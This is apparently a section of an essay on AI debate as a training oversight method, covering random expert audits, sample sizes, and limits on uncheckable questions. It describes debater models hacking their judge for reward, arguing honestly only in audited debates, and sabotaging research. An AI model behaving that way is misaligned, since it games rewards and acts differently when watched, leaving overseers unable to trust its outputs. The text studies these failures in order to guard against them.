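Expert review can reveal mistakes that all the AI judges share, provided the experts don't share them too. The developer picks some verdicts at random and asks experts to answer the same questions with more time and better tools than the original judge had. Irving similarly suggested using larger teams as a standard for the ordinary judge.

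Showing that errors are rare requires a large sample. If 1% of verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so finding none is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. For similar evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, experts would have to review about 3,000 verdicts without finding an error.

AI judges can take over only part of this work. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's biases can reduce the number of expert answers needed by more than half. The proof isn't about debate, but the limit seems relevant because debate is meant for judges who are less capable than the debaters.

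Audits could help catch judge hacking during training. In the earlier example of the Matthews correlation coefficient, Alice's average reward rose while the share of correct verdicts fell from 87% to 74%. If experts reviewed 200 random verdicts from before the drop and 200 from after it, they would probably notice the difference, and the developer could stop the training.

A random audit estimates how often verdicts are wrong, but it corrects only the errors in the sample. It is also likely to miss a rare catastrophic error. If one of 10,000 verdicts is catastrophic, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. A developer could improve the odds by sending experts every verdict on which the judges' first votes were close, along with a random sample of the rest. The random sample is still necessary because judges can agree unanimously on a wrong verdict.

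The debaters must also be unable to predict which debates the experts will review. Otherwise, they could argue honestly in those and exploit the judge in the others. The simplest solution is to choose the sample after the debates are over.

### Questions that nobody can check

The strongest independent checks are available for the tasks where debate is least needed. If a program has reliable tests, or a theorem has a formal statement that people trust, a developer can reward a model directly for passing the tests or proving the theorem. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, training with an answer key worked better than debate.

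Debate is meant for questions such as whether a research plan is promising or a long contract protects the client. Software can confirm that the contract contains a certain clause, but someone has to judge what the clause would mean in a dispute. Software can also check the calculations in a research plan, but not whether the idea is worth pursuing. Even in research that includes code and data, debate may add little. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that it had little advantage over a lone judge at spotting sabotaged work.

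These checks could cover more questions if debaters narrowed their dispute to something that software or an experiment can settle. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rest on evidence such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. But they point out that stronger models may know things they can't easily support with a source. A debate about such knowledge could end on a claim that neither the judge nor any tool can check.

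Expert audits have a similar limit. For questions that experts can settle in a week, debate might save most of that time, and an audit can show how often the debate verdicts are wrong. When no expert can settle a question, an audit can only compare the debate's verdict with another judgment that may also be wrong.
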